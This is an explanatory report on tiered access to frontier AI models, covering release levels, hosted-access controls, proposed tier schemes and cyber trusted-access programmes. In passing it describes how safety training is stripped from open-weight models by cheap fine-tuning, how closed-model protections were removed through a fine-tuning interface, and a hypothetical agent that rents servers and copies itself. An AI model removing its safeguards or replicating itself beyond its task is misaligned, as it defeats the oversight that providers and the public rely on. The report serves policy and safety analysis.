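# Tiered access to frontier AI models: who may use what, on which conditions, and how the conditions are checked

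## What does it mean to give access to an AI model in tiers?

Tiered access means offering AI models at several levels, each with its own entry conditions and its own duties for the provider, the user or both. A company may let anybody chat with a model through a filtered app, let vetted professionals use it with fewer filters, and publish a different model for anyone to download. Tiered access matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time, because an ability that helps a company find security flaws in its software can also help a criminal break in. Developers and governments already operate such tiers. People disagree about who should run them and how much they achieve when similar models are free to download.

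OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at different access levels. In its example, a user asks for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published vulnerability in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. On the ordinary version of GPT-5.5, the user gets either a notice that the chat has raised a possible cybersecurity risk or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. A professional whom OpenAI has vetted gets the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, and written instructions. If the vetted professional asks to run the exploit against a live address, the model refuses. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for jobs such as authorised penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), produces the tool for that, and OpenAI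 requires stronger verification to use it.

If the same request goes to a model on the user's own computer, there is no account to vet. The model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to, but the user can retrain it, and nobody else sees the exchange. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could train the refusals out of the two downloadable models it covers, and that OpenAI would then have no means of adding protections or revoking access.

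These cases differ mainly in where the weights are. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are freely available for download. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the user reaches the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Running a large model also takes computing power, which in practice means specialised chips. A hosting provider supplies these chips, but anyone who downloads the weights has to find their own.

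The two main safeguards are trained refusals and classifiers. Developers build refusals into the model by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Classifiers are separate filters that read requests or answers and block the harmful ones. A person running the weights on their own hardware can leave out the classifiers and fine-tune the refusals away. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that the usual training method steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability, which helps explain why undoing it costs so little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model by Meta, for under $200 of computing.

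### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides release into six levels, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. Arguments about release tend to consider only two options, open and closed.

| Level | What an outsider can do | What the provider still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Look at selected outputs, if the provider shows any | Everything, including whether anyone knows the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
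| Staged release | Use the versions already out | The timing, and every version still held back | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted access | Type requests and read answers in an app or web page | The model, the interface and the accounts | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API access | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune on the provider's servers | User tracking, rate limits, filters and revocation | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
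| Downloadable | Run, study and alter their own copy | Who receives the first copies, and licence terms that are hard to enforce | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, and also examine and reuse the training data and code | Almost nothing | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Staged release fits the list a little awkwardly because it describes a schedule more than a kind of access. A provider can also add gating at several levels. For instance, it can open a download to everybody or limit it to approved applicants. Solaiman considers gated downloads unreliable as a technical barrier because an approved researcher can send the file to a colleague, though she grants that they still make sharing harder. Holding weights back temporarily can also fail. In 2022, the weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked before the company published them, 12 days after it opened the model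 as a hosted service.

A provider loses the most control when it lets users download a model instead of using it through an API. It can withdraw API access later, but it cannot take back downloaded copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but nobody can close an open one.

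Someone who has a model's file still needs the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even at reduced numerical precision, which would cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Users can also rent chips, and some small models trained to imitate larger ones run on a personal computer. Cost is therefore an unofficial and imperfect restriction, more likely to stop a student than a state. For this reason, Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, expect the risk of malicious users repurposing the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

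### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the case for keeping models hosted, an approach it calls structured access. It starts from the idea that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool. A provider that keeps the file on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, designed to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from getting around the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding the system. He calls the measures against harmful use "use controls", and they can be built into the software or be procedural. In his example, a developer that does not want a language model giving medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want the model for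 diagnosis. Use controls do little if the user can remove them, so the provider also needs controls on modification and reproduction. It withholds the weights and training code, protects its servers against theft, and limits the number of queries so that nobody can train a copy on the model's answers.

Shevlane doubts that the alternative of publishing most of a model and withholding the dangerous part can work, because no amount of information lets people do only the beneficial things. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive outputs, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but people who found a substitute online could use it fully.

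In principle, a provider can build structured access into software that runs on the user's own machine, for example by encrypting the weights so that they work only with a key, or by adding weights that ruin the model's performance if someone alters them. Shevlane describes this as difficult and treats the cloud as the natural setting for structured access.

Critics often object that tiered access gives a great deal of power to a few companies, which also make money from selling access. Shevlane replies that open release does not spread power in the way people assume, because it lets each user do as they like with their own copy but gives them no say over what others do with theirs. That seems right, but it does not show that a company will use its control well, and Shevlane himself looks to governments or independent bodies to set the rules on access.

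### What a provider can still do after release

Most of the value of hosting lies in what the provider can do later, when something goes wrong that testing did not catch. O'Brien and colleagues catalogued the ways of restricting a model already in use; Shevlane and Toh and Jain also count monitoring and updates among the provider's powers. Together the controls are these:

- Monitoring: the provider records how people use the model, and staff or software search the records for signs of abuse.
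- Blocking and allowlisting: the provider cuts off particular users or groups, or keeps the service running only for those on an approved list.
- Rate limits: the provider caps the number of prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications, which slows down misuse that depends on volume.
- Output filters: a classifier holds back dangerous answers, such as apparent malware or the genome sequence of a virus.
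- Feature limits: the provider switches off fine-tuning, web browsing or the use of other software, or shortens the text a model can take in at once.
- Use restrictions: the provider forbids certain applications and bans customers who build them, which requires knowing who the customers are.
- Safety updates: the provider retrains the model or replaces a filter, and the change reaches everyone who uses the hosted version.
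- Withdrawal: the provider takes the model off the market, cuts the power to its servers or deletes it.

Some companies have withdrawn a model entirely. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. Few businesses had built anything on either by then, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that a company will be less willing to pull a model that many others depend on. In such a case, an allowlist can let an emergency service keep its access while everybody else loses theirs. O'Brien and colleagues also say that the restrictions in their catalogue are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models.

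### GPT-2, an early test

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation by email and abusive posts on social media. OpenAI therefore published it in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters (roughly, the number of weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In the meantime, it worked with four research organisations, giving partners the model under a non-commercial legal agreement, a secure interface to the larger versions, or both.

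OpenAI used the partners' results in its later decisions. In a Cornell University survey, text from the largest model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Although others had by then released larger models, it said it had kept to the schedule to give the field a test case.

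It is hard to say how much the nine-month delay achieved. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and decided against publishing, while another group published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. OpenAI watched public forums for misuse but admitted that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The lack of visible misuse may mean that the delay worked, or only that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth abusing. Shevlane does not count the episode as structured access, because holding back the larger sizes withheld harmless abilities along with risky ones, and OpenAI put no controls on modifying the versions it had released.

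### Model, user and use

A provider can vary access by model, by user or by use. OpenAI varied it by model with GPT-2, releasing the smaller versions first. Providers that vet users vary it by user. With GPT-3, the successor that OpenAI offered through an API in 2020, access also depended on use. Shevlane reports that OpenAI considered extracting keywords from a passage generally safe, banned spam, and judged social media posts case by case. Current programmes combine all three approaches. In late 2026, OpenAI was limiting its most permissive cyber models to approved organisations, for use on systems that those organisations own or have permission to test.

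Keeping the three apart helps avoid a confusion that Toh and Jain see throughout the debate, between how capable a system may become and who may have a given capability, on what terms. For example, OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of the two cyber versions of GPT-5.5, mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable. A rule about access would therefore distinguish between two versions that a rule about capability would treat almost alike. People who confuse these questions may wrongly assume that every gain in capability should reach everyone, or restrict small models that could do little damage because they are afraid of large ones.

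### Duties, and the means of checking them

Tiering rests on the idea that duties should grow with the power a provider hands over. Toh and Jain argue that access should become narrower and more conditional as systems become more capable, more autonomous and able to do more harm. On a hosted service, a provider can apply this principle fairly directly by asking more of customers and monitoring them more closely as it removes safeguards. Monitoring is never perfect. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its own fine-tuning interface, though in such a case the provider can at least notice and shut the account.

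The principle is hard to enforce once a model's weights are released. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model, connect it to other software and pass it on. That is more power than any hosted customer has, so they should carry the heaviest duties under this principle, but the provider can no longer see whether they fulfil them. Licence terms still apply, but people may ignore them. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), Meta's licence prohibited military applications, and people allegedly used its models for them anyway. The developer's safety tests also become much less informative, because they cover the model it published and not the versions that others make from it.

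Developers cannot easily fix this and keep everything people like about open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list by Kapoor and colleagues of what sets open models apart: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run and adapt a model locally, and the provider's inability to rescind access or monitor use. All of these follow from the user having the file. An organisation that must keep sensitive records on its own premises wants a model that no outside company can look into, and some safety research needs direct access to the weights, which an ordinary API does not give.

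One response is to impose the duties before release, while the developer can still decide whether to release the model. Tse and colleagues argue that the capability levels that trigger extra caution should be lower for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because restricted access and working safeguards reduce the risk from a hosted model.

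## Which tier schemes have been proposed, and how do they sort models and users?

A developer that sets stricter limits for open weights still has to decide what to do with a model that exceeds them. It can keep the model to itself, sell hosted access, or send copies to a few people it trusts. Researchers have proposed several procedures for making that choice, some based on the recipient's intended use, some on the evidence that the model is safe, and some on who the recipient is. Toh and Jain try to express most of this in two formulas.

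### Matching access to the purpose

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) examined three common reasons for publishing a model's weights: outsiders can check the model for faults, more people can build on it, and control over AI spreads beyond a few companies. For each reason, they compared what open release would deliver with what a developer could get by less risky means. They argued that some later models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, but might become safe to publish once society had better defences. They did not claim that any model from 2023 was too dangerous to publish.

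The procedure begins with a risk assessment. Testers can fine-tune the model before release, because others will certainly do so afterwards. If the assessment finds serious threats that the benefits of publishing do not outweigh, the developer's default is to look for an alternative to publishing.

The access route depends on the recipient's work. Someone who measures how a model behaves often only needs to send prompts and read the answers. Someone who wants to change its behaviour has to fine-tune it, perhaps through a research API, which gives freer permissions than ordinary customers get. Interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside a model, need access to nearly all of it, so a gated download may suit them best. Companies that want to connect the model to their own services could write plug-ins, which the developer or an outside auditor would review before release.

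Seger and colleagues want a developer that offers a gated download to vet each recipient and record the proposed use, the recipient's past activities and the source of the funding. They also want the developer to put a unique fingerprint on each copy of the weights where possible, which could help it trace a leak.

They also turn staged release, OpenAI's method for GPT-2, into a test of whether to publish the weights at all. The developer keeps each version behind an API, monitors how people use it and adds protections before the next stage. Having to add many protections is a good reason not to publish the weights, since the protections would not last after publication. The test works only if the people who would misuse the model try to do so while the company is monitoring it. It also delays the developer, and a competitor can win its customers in the meantime unless regulators make every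 developer go through the same stages.

Seger and colleagues accept that these alternatives do not provide every benefit of releasing the weights. They think open release helps most with finding new uses for a model, because people can adapt it freely and test it inside their own products. They are less convinced that it spreads control over AI, since few groups have the money and chips to train a frontier model from scratch, and a large company can fold outsiders' improvements back into its own products. To spread control, they suggest citizens' assemblies, democratically chosen oversight boards, and regulation. These may be good ideas, but they would not let a hospital, for example, run a model on its own machines.

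A developer that chooses who gets access may, when it has too many applications, favour people it knows or people whose research helps it sell the product. Even an independent researcher can end up studying only the questions that the company's permissions allow. Seger and colleagues therefore suggest that a body representing several groups should grant research access, and they mention the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which was new at the time, as a candidate. They expect governments to enforce the rules on release when the stakes are high enough. Courts can hold a developer liable only after it has released the model, and open weights can't be recalled by then.

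### Proving that a model is safe enough to publish

*Beyond the Binary*, a report by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, applies tiers to the release of weights. Its main rule is that a developer should open a model only as far as it can show that doing so is safe. To meet this standard, the developer cannot simply point out that nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with an open model.

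In the centre's plan, AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, take the lead in writing the tests and setting the risk thresholds. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure help them work out what a misuser would need. The centre recommends the safety case, a format that the UK AI Security Institute uses, in which somebody makes a precise claim about safety and backs it with evidence and a chain of reasoning. The developer then has four possible outcomes:

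- It publishes the weights. The centre expects this for most systems, and it sees no need to withdraw existing models that a credible standard would rate as low-risk.
- It opens a verified-access programme, in which researchers with checked credentials may download the weights. This is for frontier models that exceed a threshold but have clear scientific value.
- It offers a sandbox, an isolated environment where people can experiment with the model without handling the weights.
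- It does not release the model, because none of these channels is safe enough.

The centre takes the verified-access idea from medical research. Scientists already apply for sensitive data from UK Biobank and from dbGaP, a US database of genetic and health information, and must meet security standards when they receive it. These programmes show that an institution can vet researchers routinely. They are less reassuring about leaks, because a leaked health record harms the person it describes, whereas a leaked frontier model would give its abilities to everybody who downloads it. Solaiman's doubts about gated downloads apply here too.

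*Beyond the Binary* compares two models from 2025 to show why developers need a shared standard. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anybody could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined capability benchmarks. The comparison is weaker than it looks, as the centre partly admits, because general benchmarks do not measure weapons risk. A model could score higher because it is better at mathematics, even if it is worse at virology. Still, nobody outside the two companies could tell which model was more dangerous, and a common test would have given them a way to find out.

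The report leaves the institutes to decide where the thresholds should lie, and its example from biology suggests that they would have trouble agreeing. The US National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation both studied how AI might help someone make a biological weapon. Both concluded that AI could not yet do the whole job and that the person would still need a lot of expertise. But the Academies looked mainly at specialised tools for designing things like proteins, while RAND looked at general language models and was much more alarmed by how close they were getting to expert level. The centre also notes that the UK's institute concentrates on frontier safety and Singapore's on particular applications. A developer might therefore pass in one country with evidence that would not satisfy testers in another.

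### Sorting the users

Access can also depend on what a user can do for other people. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed "differential access" for cybersecurity in *Asymmetry by Design*. Under this approach, developers should shape access to AI with advanced cyber skills so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. IAPS argues that developers mostly ask how criminals could misuse a skill and forget to ask which defenders could safely use it. Attackers may get similar tools anyway, by using open models slightly behind the frontier or stealing a better one, and defenders will fall behind if they get nothing in the meantime.

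The developer runs the procedure and first rates the model's cyber skills on a UK AI Security Institute scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). Level 3 corresponds to a practitioner with three to ten years of experience. The model's highest rating in any area applies overall, so a model rated 2 for one skill and 5 for another counts as a 5.

Next, the developer sets a goal, such as finding flaws in widely used open-source software, and lists the organisations that could help. It rates these on two things. "Maturity" means how well an organisation protects itself and whether it has the staff to use the tool. "Criticality" means how many other people depend on it. Only then does the developer choose one of the three approaches that IAPS describes:

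- Promote Access, for lower-risk skills: the developer releases them widely, perhaps with open weights, and encourages defenders to adopt them.
- Manage Access, for medium-risk skills: it controls who gets them and favours certain defenders.
- Deny by Default, for the highest-risk skills: it gives them to a select few.

The institute offers an example of how Manage Access might divide users. Companies that make operating systems or major security products get the full model with minimal safeguards, to the point where they can automate operations that look plainly malicious. Smaller security firms and independent researchers can have it write a demonstration exploit but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everybody else gets the ordinary safeguards. In return for advanced access, an organisation should have no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, be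 able to oversee how its staff use the model, and have a record of dealing with security incidents. (The institute calls the most privileged group Tier 1. Toh and Jain number their tiers the other way round.)

The scheme could deny advanced access to the organisations that need it most. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets, and many cannot afford decent security. The institute wants such critical organisations to have priority, but it also recommends giving advanced access only to organisations that meet the baseline, which a struggling water utility may well not do. It suggests giving these organisations extra support and reaching many of them indirectly, through the software suppliers and security firms that serve them.

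One of its example schemes goes further and gives users no access to the model. An operator, possibly a government, holds a very capable system and runs simulated attacks for organisations that want to find their weak points. Seger and colleagues had suggested something similar for medicine, where a designated user could run a drug-discovery system that can also design toxins, and the public would get the medicines but not the system. This arrangement seems to suit people who need a result more than a tool, but it does little for someone who wants to invent a use that the operator has not thought of.

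Sorting organisations by maturity also rewards those that are already strong. The institute concedes that badly designed tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and lead to lawsuits. Each organisation that gets the most powerful version also becomes a more attractive target for thieves.

In this scheme, the developer chooses which defenders get access, and governments have a supporting role. IAPS's follow-up memo, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, recommends that governments provide standard tests and data, pay for defensive research, write guidance on access controls, and give developers incentives to serve important defenders. Governments would also help local authorities and infrastructure operators adopt the tools.

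### Three tiers and four axes

Toh and Jain want a regime that covers every AI system, from a teaching aid to a frontier agent. They name its tiers after the systems' uses.

| | Tier 1: AI for Learning | Tier 2: AI for Exploration | Tier 3: Full-Scale Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Education, training and AI literacy | Research, development and experiments | The most capable and most consequential work |
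| Capability | Limited on purpose | Substantial, but below the frontier | At or near the frontier |
| Access | Anyone, even anonymously | Registered users, with stricter terms as capability rises | Vetted organisations with vetted purposes |
| Weights | Open | Open or gated, depending on the level within the tier | Not available to the public |
| Records | None needed | Users' identities and their use | Identities, full logs and the origin of the system |
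| Provider's controls after release | Mostly unnecessary | Monitoring and revocation where access is gated | Monitoring, limits, revocation, updates and withdrawal |
| Accountability | Minimal | Identified users and organisations | Contracts and institutions |

An assessor places a system in a tier by scoring it on four axes. The first is capability, estimated from the computing used in training, benchmarks, and tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons. The tests for dangerous abilities should count most at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.

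The second axis is autonomy, which has five levels. At level 0, the system only answers prompts. At level 1, it uses tools within a single turn, with a person confirming. At level 2, it carries out plans of several steps and stops at checkpoints for a person to review its work. At level 3, it works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world. At level 4, it can acquire resources, start further agents or change how it is deployed. Levels 3 and 4 move a system towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in a lower tier.

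The third axis is the domain. A system for designing biological molecules, running a power grid or trading on financial markets belongs in a higher tier than an equally capable general-purpose one, because its mistakes do more harm.

The fourth combines declared use with evidence of safety. A system offered for research goes in Tier 2 at least, and one offered for autonomous operation goes in Tier 3. The declaration cannot lower the tier, so a developer cannot move a frontier model down by calling it educational. The safety evidence includes the system's test results, its history of incidents and whether its safeguards survive attempts to remove them through training. A developer without good evidence gets the narrowest access that the tier permits, or its system moves up a tier until the developer can supply some.

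Each axis gives a score of 1, 2 or 3, and the highest score decides:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Here T is the tier, and the other letters stand for the scores on capability, autonomy, domain and use/safety. A second formula limits how widely anyone may share the system:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). B is the widest access permitted for a system, given its capability, autonomy, domain consequences and use/safety record. B must never rise when capability, autonomy or domain consequences rise, and must never fall when demonstrated safety improves. B reaches 0 at C_max, the capability level above which, in their view, nobody should build or deploy a system.

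A developer could apply these rules to itself, or a legislature could write thresholds into law. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes. An international standards body would publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet standards.

### A room-booking agent in the top tier

Suppose a university group uses a small language model to build an agent that books meeting rooms. The group offers the agent to researchers who study how AI agents divide up work. When requests pile up, the agent rents more server space and starts copies of itself.

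The model is weak, so T_C = 1. Meeting rooms are not a high-consequence domain, so T_D = 1. The group offers the agent for research, which gives T_S = 2, assuming that its safety evidence is in order. But an agent that rents servers and copies itself is at autonomy level 4. If that counts as a 3, the result is:

T = max(1, 3, 1, 2) = 3

The room-booking agent is now in the same tier as a frontier model that could help attack a power grid. The group may not publish the weights, only vetted organisations may use the agent, and someone must keep full logs.

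The maximum rule has some justification, because an agent that copies itself onto rented servers could run up a large bill or swamp a booking system before anybody noticed. Toh and Jain give weight to autonomy because, they say, it multiplies the consequences of any misuse or fault. But if autonomy multiplies harm, it would be more natural to multiply the two, and a small harm times a large number can still be fairly small. The maximum rule ignores how small the harm is. Toh and Jain also accept open weights for weak models because even an altered version can do only limited damage, and it is hard to see why that reasoning should stop applying when the model has a server account.

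Autonomy comes largely from the software around the model, so the group could easily reduce it by removing the server rental and making the agent wait for a person's approval at each stage. That would bring the agent down to level 2 and probably to Tier 2, although Toh and Jain do not assign a tier to that level. However, if the underlying small model has open weights, as Tier 1 models should, any user can put the server rental back.

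There is still a decent case for the maximum rule, because it stops a developer from offsetting a dangerous ability with low scores elsewhere. Scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1 might describe a general-purpose model that could help someone design a pathogen, but that only answers prompts and whose developer offers it for education. Averaging them gives 1.5, which hides the high score for the dangerous ability. IAPS presumably lets the highest cyber rating decide for the same reason.

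Because a single 3 is enough to put a system in the top tier, this rule produces more false alarms. If each of the four scores had a 5% chance of wrongly coming out as a 3, and the errors were independent, about 19% of harmless systems would end up in the top tier (1 − 0.95⁴). The errors in real assessments would probably not be independent, so the true figure could be lower, but adding more axes would tend to raise it. The tier also doesn't show which score caused it, and an agent that books rooms needs different precautions from a model with dangerous knowledge of virology. Assessors could fix this fairly easily by publishing the four scores along with the tier.

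### What the access formula leaves open

The formula for access breadth, B, specifies the direction in which access should change with capability, C, but not by how much, so very different policies satisfy it. One regulator could choose B = 1 − C/C_max and another B = (1 − C/C_max)¹⁰. At half the maximum capability, the first policy allows an access breadth of 0.5 and the second about 0.001.

A third regulator could choose B = 1 − (C/C_max)¹⁰⁰. This function also never rises with capability and falls to 0 at the ceiling. But at 90% of the maximum capability it still allows a breadth of 0.99997, which is practically unrestricted download. Toh and Jain designed their framework largely to prevent that policy, yet their conditions do not rule it out. The conditions also allow B to stay level when autonomy, domain or safety changes, and all three functions ignore these variables.

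The two formulas can disagree. The maximum rule puts the room-booking agent in Tier 3 and forbids public weights. The third regulator's function gives the same agent almost unlimited access, because the agent's capability is low and the function does not include autonomy. Toh and Jain describe the limit on access as following from the tier criteria, but no equation connects T to X. A regulator would have to add one, for example by setting a maximum breadth for each tier.

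It would also have to define the values between 0 and 1, since it is not obvious whether a gated download for 50 laboratories should score higher than a filtered app for ten million people. The use/safety variable S is also unclear because it combines two factors with opposite effects in one number. Better safety evidence should widen access, while a riskier declared use should narrow it. Splitting S into two variables would fix this.

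Toh and Jain give another version of the limit that is closer to something a regulator could use. The regulator sets the highest expected risk it will tolerate, R_max, then widens access, which weakens controls such as logging and revocation, until the expected risk reaches that level. The approach is sensible and makes clear what would have to be estimated, but the estimates are hard to make. Nobody has reliable figures for how much an extra thousand users raise the chance of a rare disaster, and the paper supplies neither a method for estimating the risk nor a value for R_max. Toh and Jain themselves call the framework a matter of governance that depends on a young science of evaluation. The formulas are probably best read as a compact statement of the principle, and regulators would still have to make the main decisions.

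### Why training compute is only a first screen

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, seems to offer a way to set numerical thresholds in these schemes. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and two assessors with the same records should get the same answer. The EU sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, set reporting thresholds at 10^26.

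Compute thresholds become less reliable as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. An equally capable version of a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10^24 in three years, well below a threshold of 10^25. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more models that exceed it only because their developers trained them inefficiently.

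A model can also become more capable after its main training run. A user can fine-tune it or connect it to tools with a small fraction of the original compute, which barely changes the training total. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, for instance, wrote supporting software that let existing models carry out complicated network attacks they had previously failed at. The total also doesn't reflect what data the developer used. A fairly small model trained mostly on biological data might be dangerous in biology and harmless in every other field.

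For these reasons, Toh and Jain say that a high compute count should place a model in at least a certain tier, but a low count should not keep it out of a higher one. Assessors then run benchmarks, which cost more. Benchmark scores can be unreliable because the questions may have been in a model's training data, and they no longer distinguish between models once most get nearly everything right. Tests for dangerous abilities come last because they are the most expensive and the most informative.

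If a huge training run produces a mediocre model, a strict floor would keep that model in a high tier even after the dangerous-ability tests had found nothing alarming. Toh and Jain want those tests to count most in setting the boundary of the top tier, which suggests that the tests should override the floor, but they do not spell out how to combine the two.

Even so, a rough screen is useful when the models differ enough. *Beyond the Binary* found that among the ten most downloaded text models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, some were about 400 times the size of others. Size is different from training compute, and neither measures danger, but an evaluator with limited staff and time could reasonably use either to decide which models to test first.

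### The schemes compared

| Proposal | What it sorts | Test for the tier | Duties that follow | Who would administer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues | Ways of sharing a model, matched to the recipient's work | Risk assessment that includes fine-tuning; do the benefits of open release outweigh the threats? | Vetting and records for gated downloads; observation between release stages | Developers, under standards set by several groups; governments enforce them when stakes are high, and a separate body could hand out research access |
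| *Beyond the Binary* | Open-weight releases | Demonstrated safety against agreed thresholds, which the report does not set | Testing before release; checked credentials and security standards for restricted downloads | AI safety institutes develop the thresholds; developers run the access channels |
| IAPS | Cyber skills of models, and the defenders who want them | Highest cyber rating, combined with the defender's maturity and criticality | Baseline security, oversight of use and a record of handling incidents | Developers, with tests, money and guidance from governments |
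| Toh and Jain | All AI systems, including agents | Highest score on capability, autonomy, domain and use/safety | From none in Tier 1 to vetting, full logs and non-public weights in Tier 3 | National AI safety institutes and an international standards body |

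## What must users do to get fewer restrictions on a hosted model?

Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes, which relax a model's safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. The cybersecurity programmes have the most detailed rules, and both companies have similar programmes for biology. Applicants usually have to prove their identity, show that they do the work they describe, secure their accounts, and let the provider keep records of how they use the model.

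Many people who write or protect software don't need to apply for fewer restrictions, because the ordinary safeguards already let them do a lot. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Any customer can use Fable to look for flaws in software, but its safeguards send requests for an exploit, a penetration test or a scan of a compiled program to one of Anthropic's Opus models, which have their own cyber safeguards. Only vetted users can use Mythos, whose safeguards allow more of this work.

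### From chosen partners to an application form

At first, Anthropic chose the users itself. On 7 April 2026, it gave 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to scan their own code and open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work.

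Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the project added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including more from the power, water and healthcare sectors. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect over 100 million people, which is close to what IAPS calls criticality. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

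Anthropic could not reach most defenders by picking partners one at a time. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 100,000 needed them, Glasswing's roughly 200 partners would be 0.2% of that group.

Anthropic had a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which anybody with a legitimate defensive purpose could apply to join. It was free, but Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* limited it to the Opus and Sonnet models, so an approved security team still could not use Mythos. Anthropic merged the two schemes on 6 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the new CVP has three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1 and future models.

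### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, lists the conditions as of early December 2026. Its security controls involve multi-factor authentication and API keys. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A fake login page cannot capture the phishing-resistant kind, such as a hardware key. An API key is a code that a program uses to reach the model, so anyone who steals it can use the account.

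| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days; company accounts and devices; outbound network controls; background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
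| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of high demand | None |

Defense Access is for people who protect systems. They can use the models to respond to break-ins, analyse malware, write rules that detect attacks, and check whether a reported flaw is real. An individual proves their identity with a physical government photo ID and may also need to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work and accept the terms.

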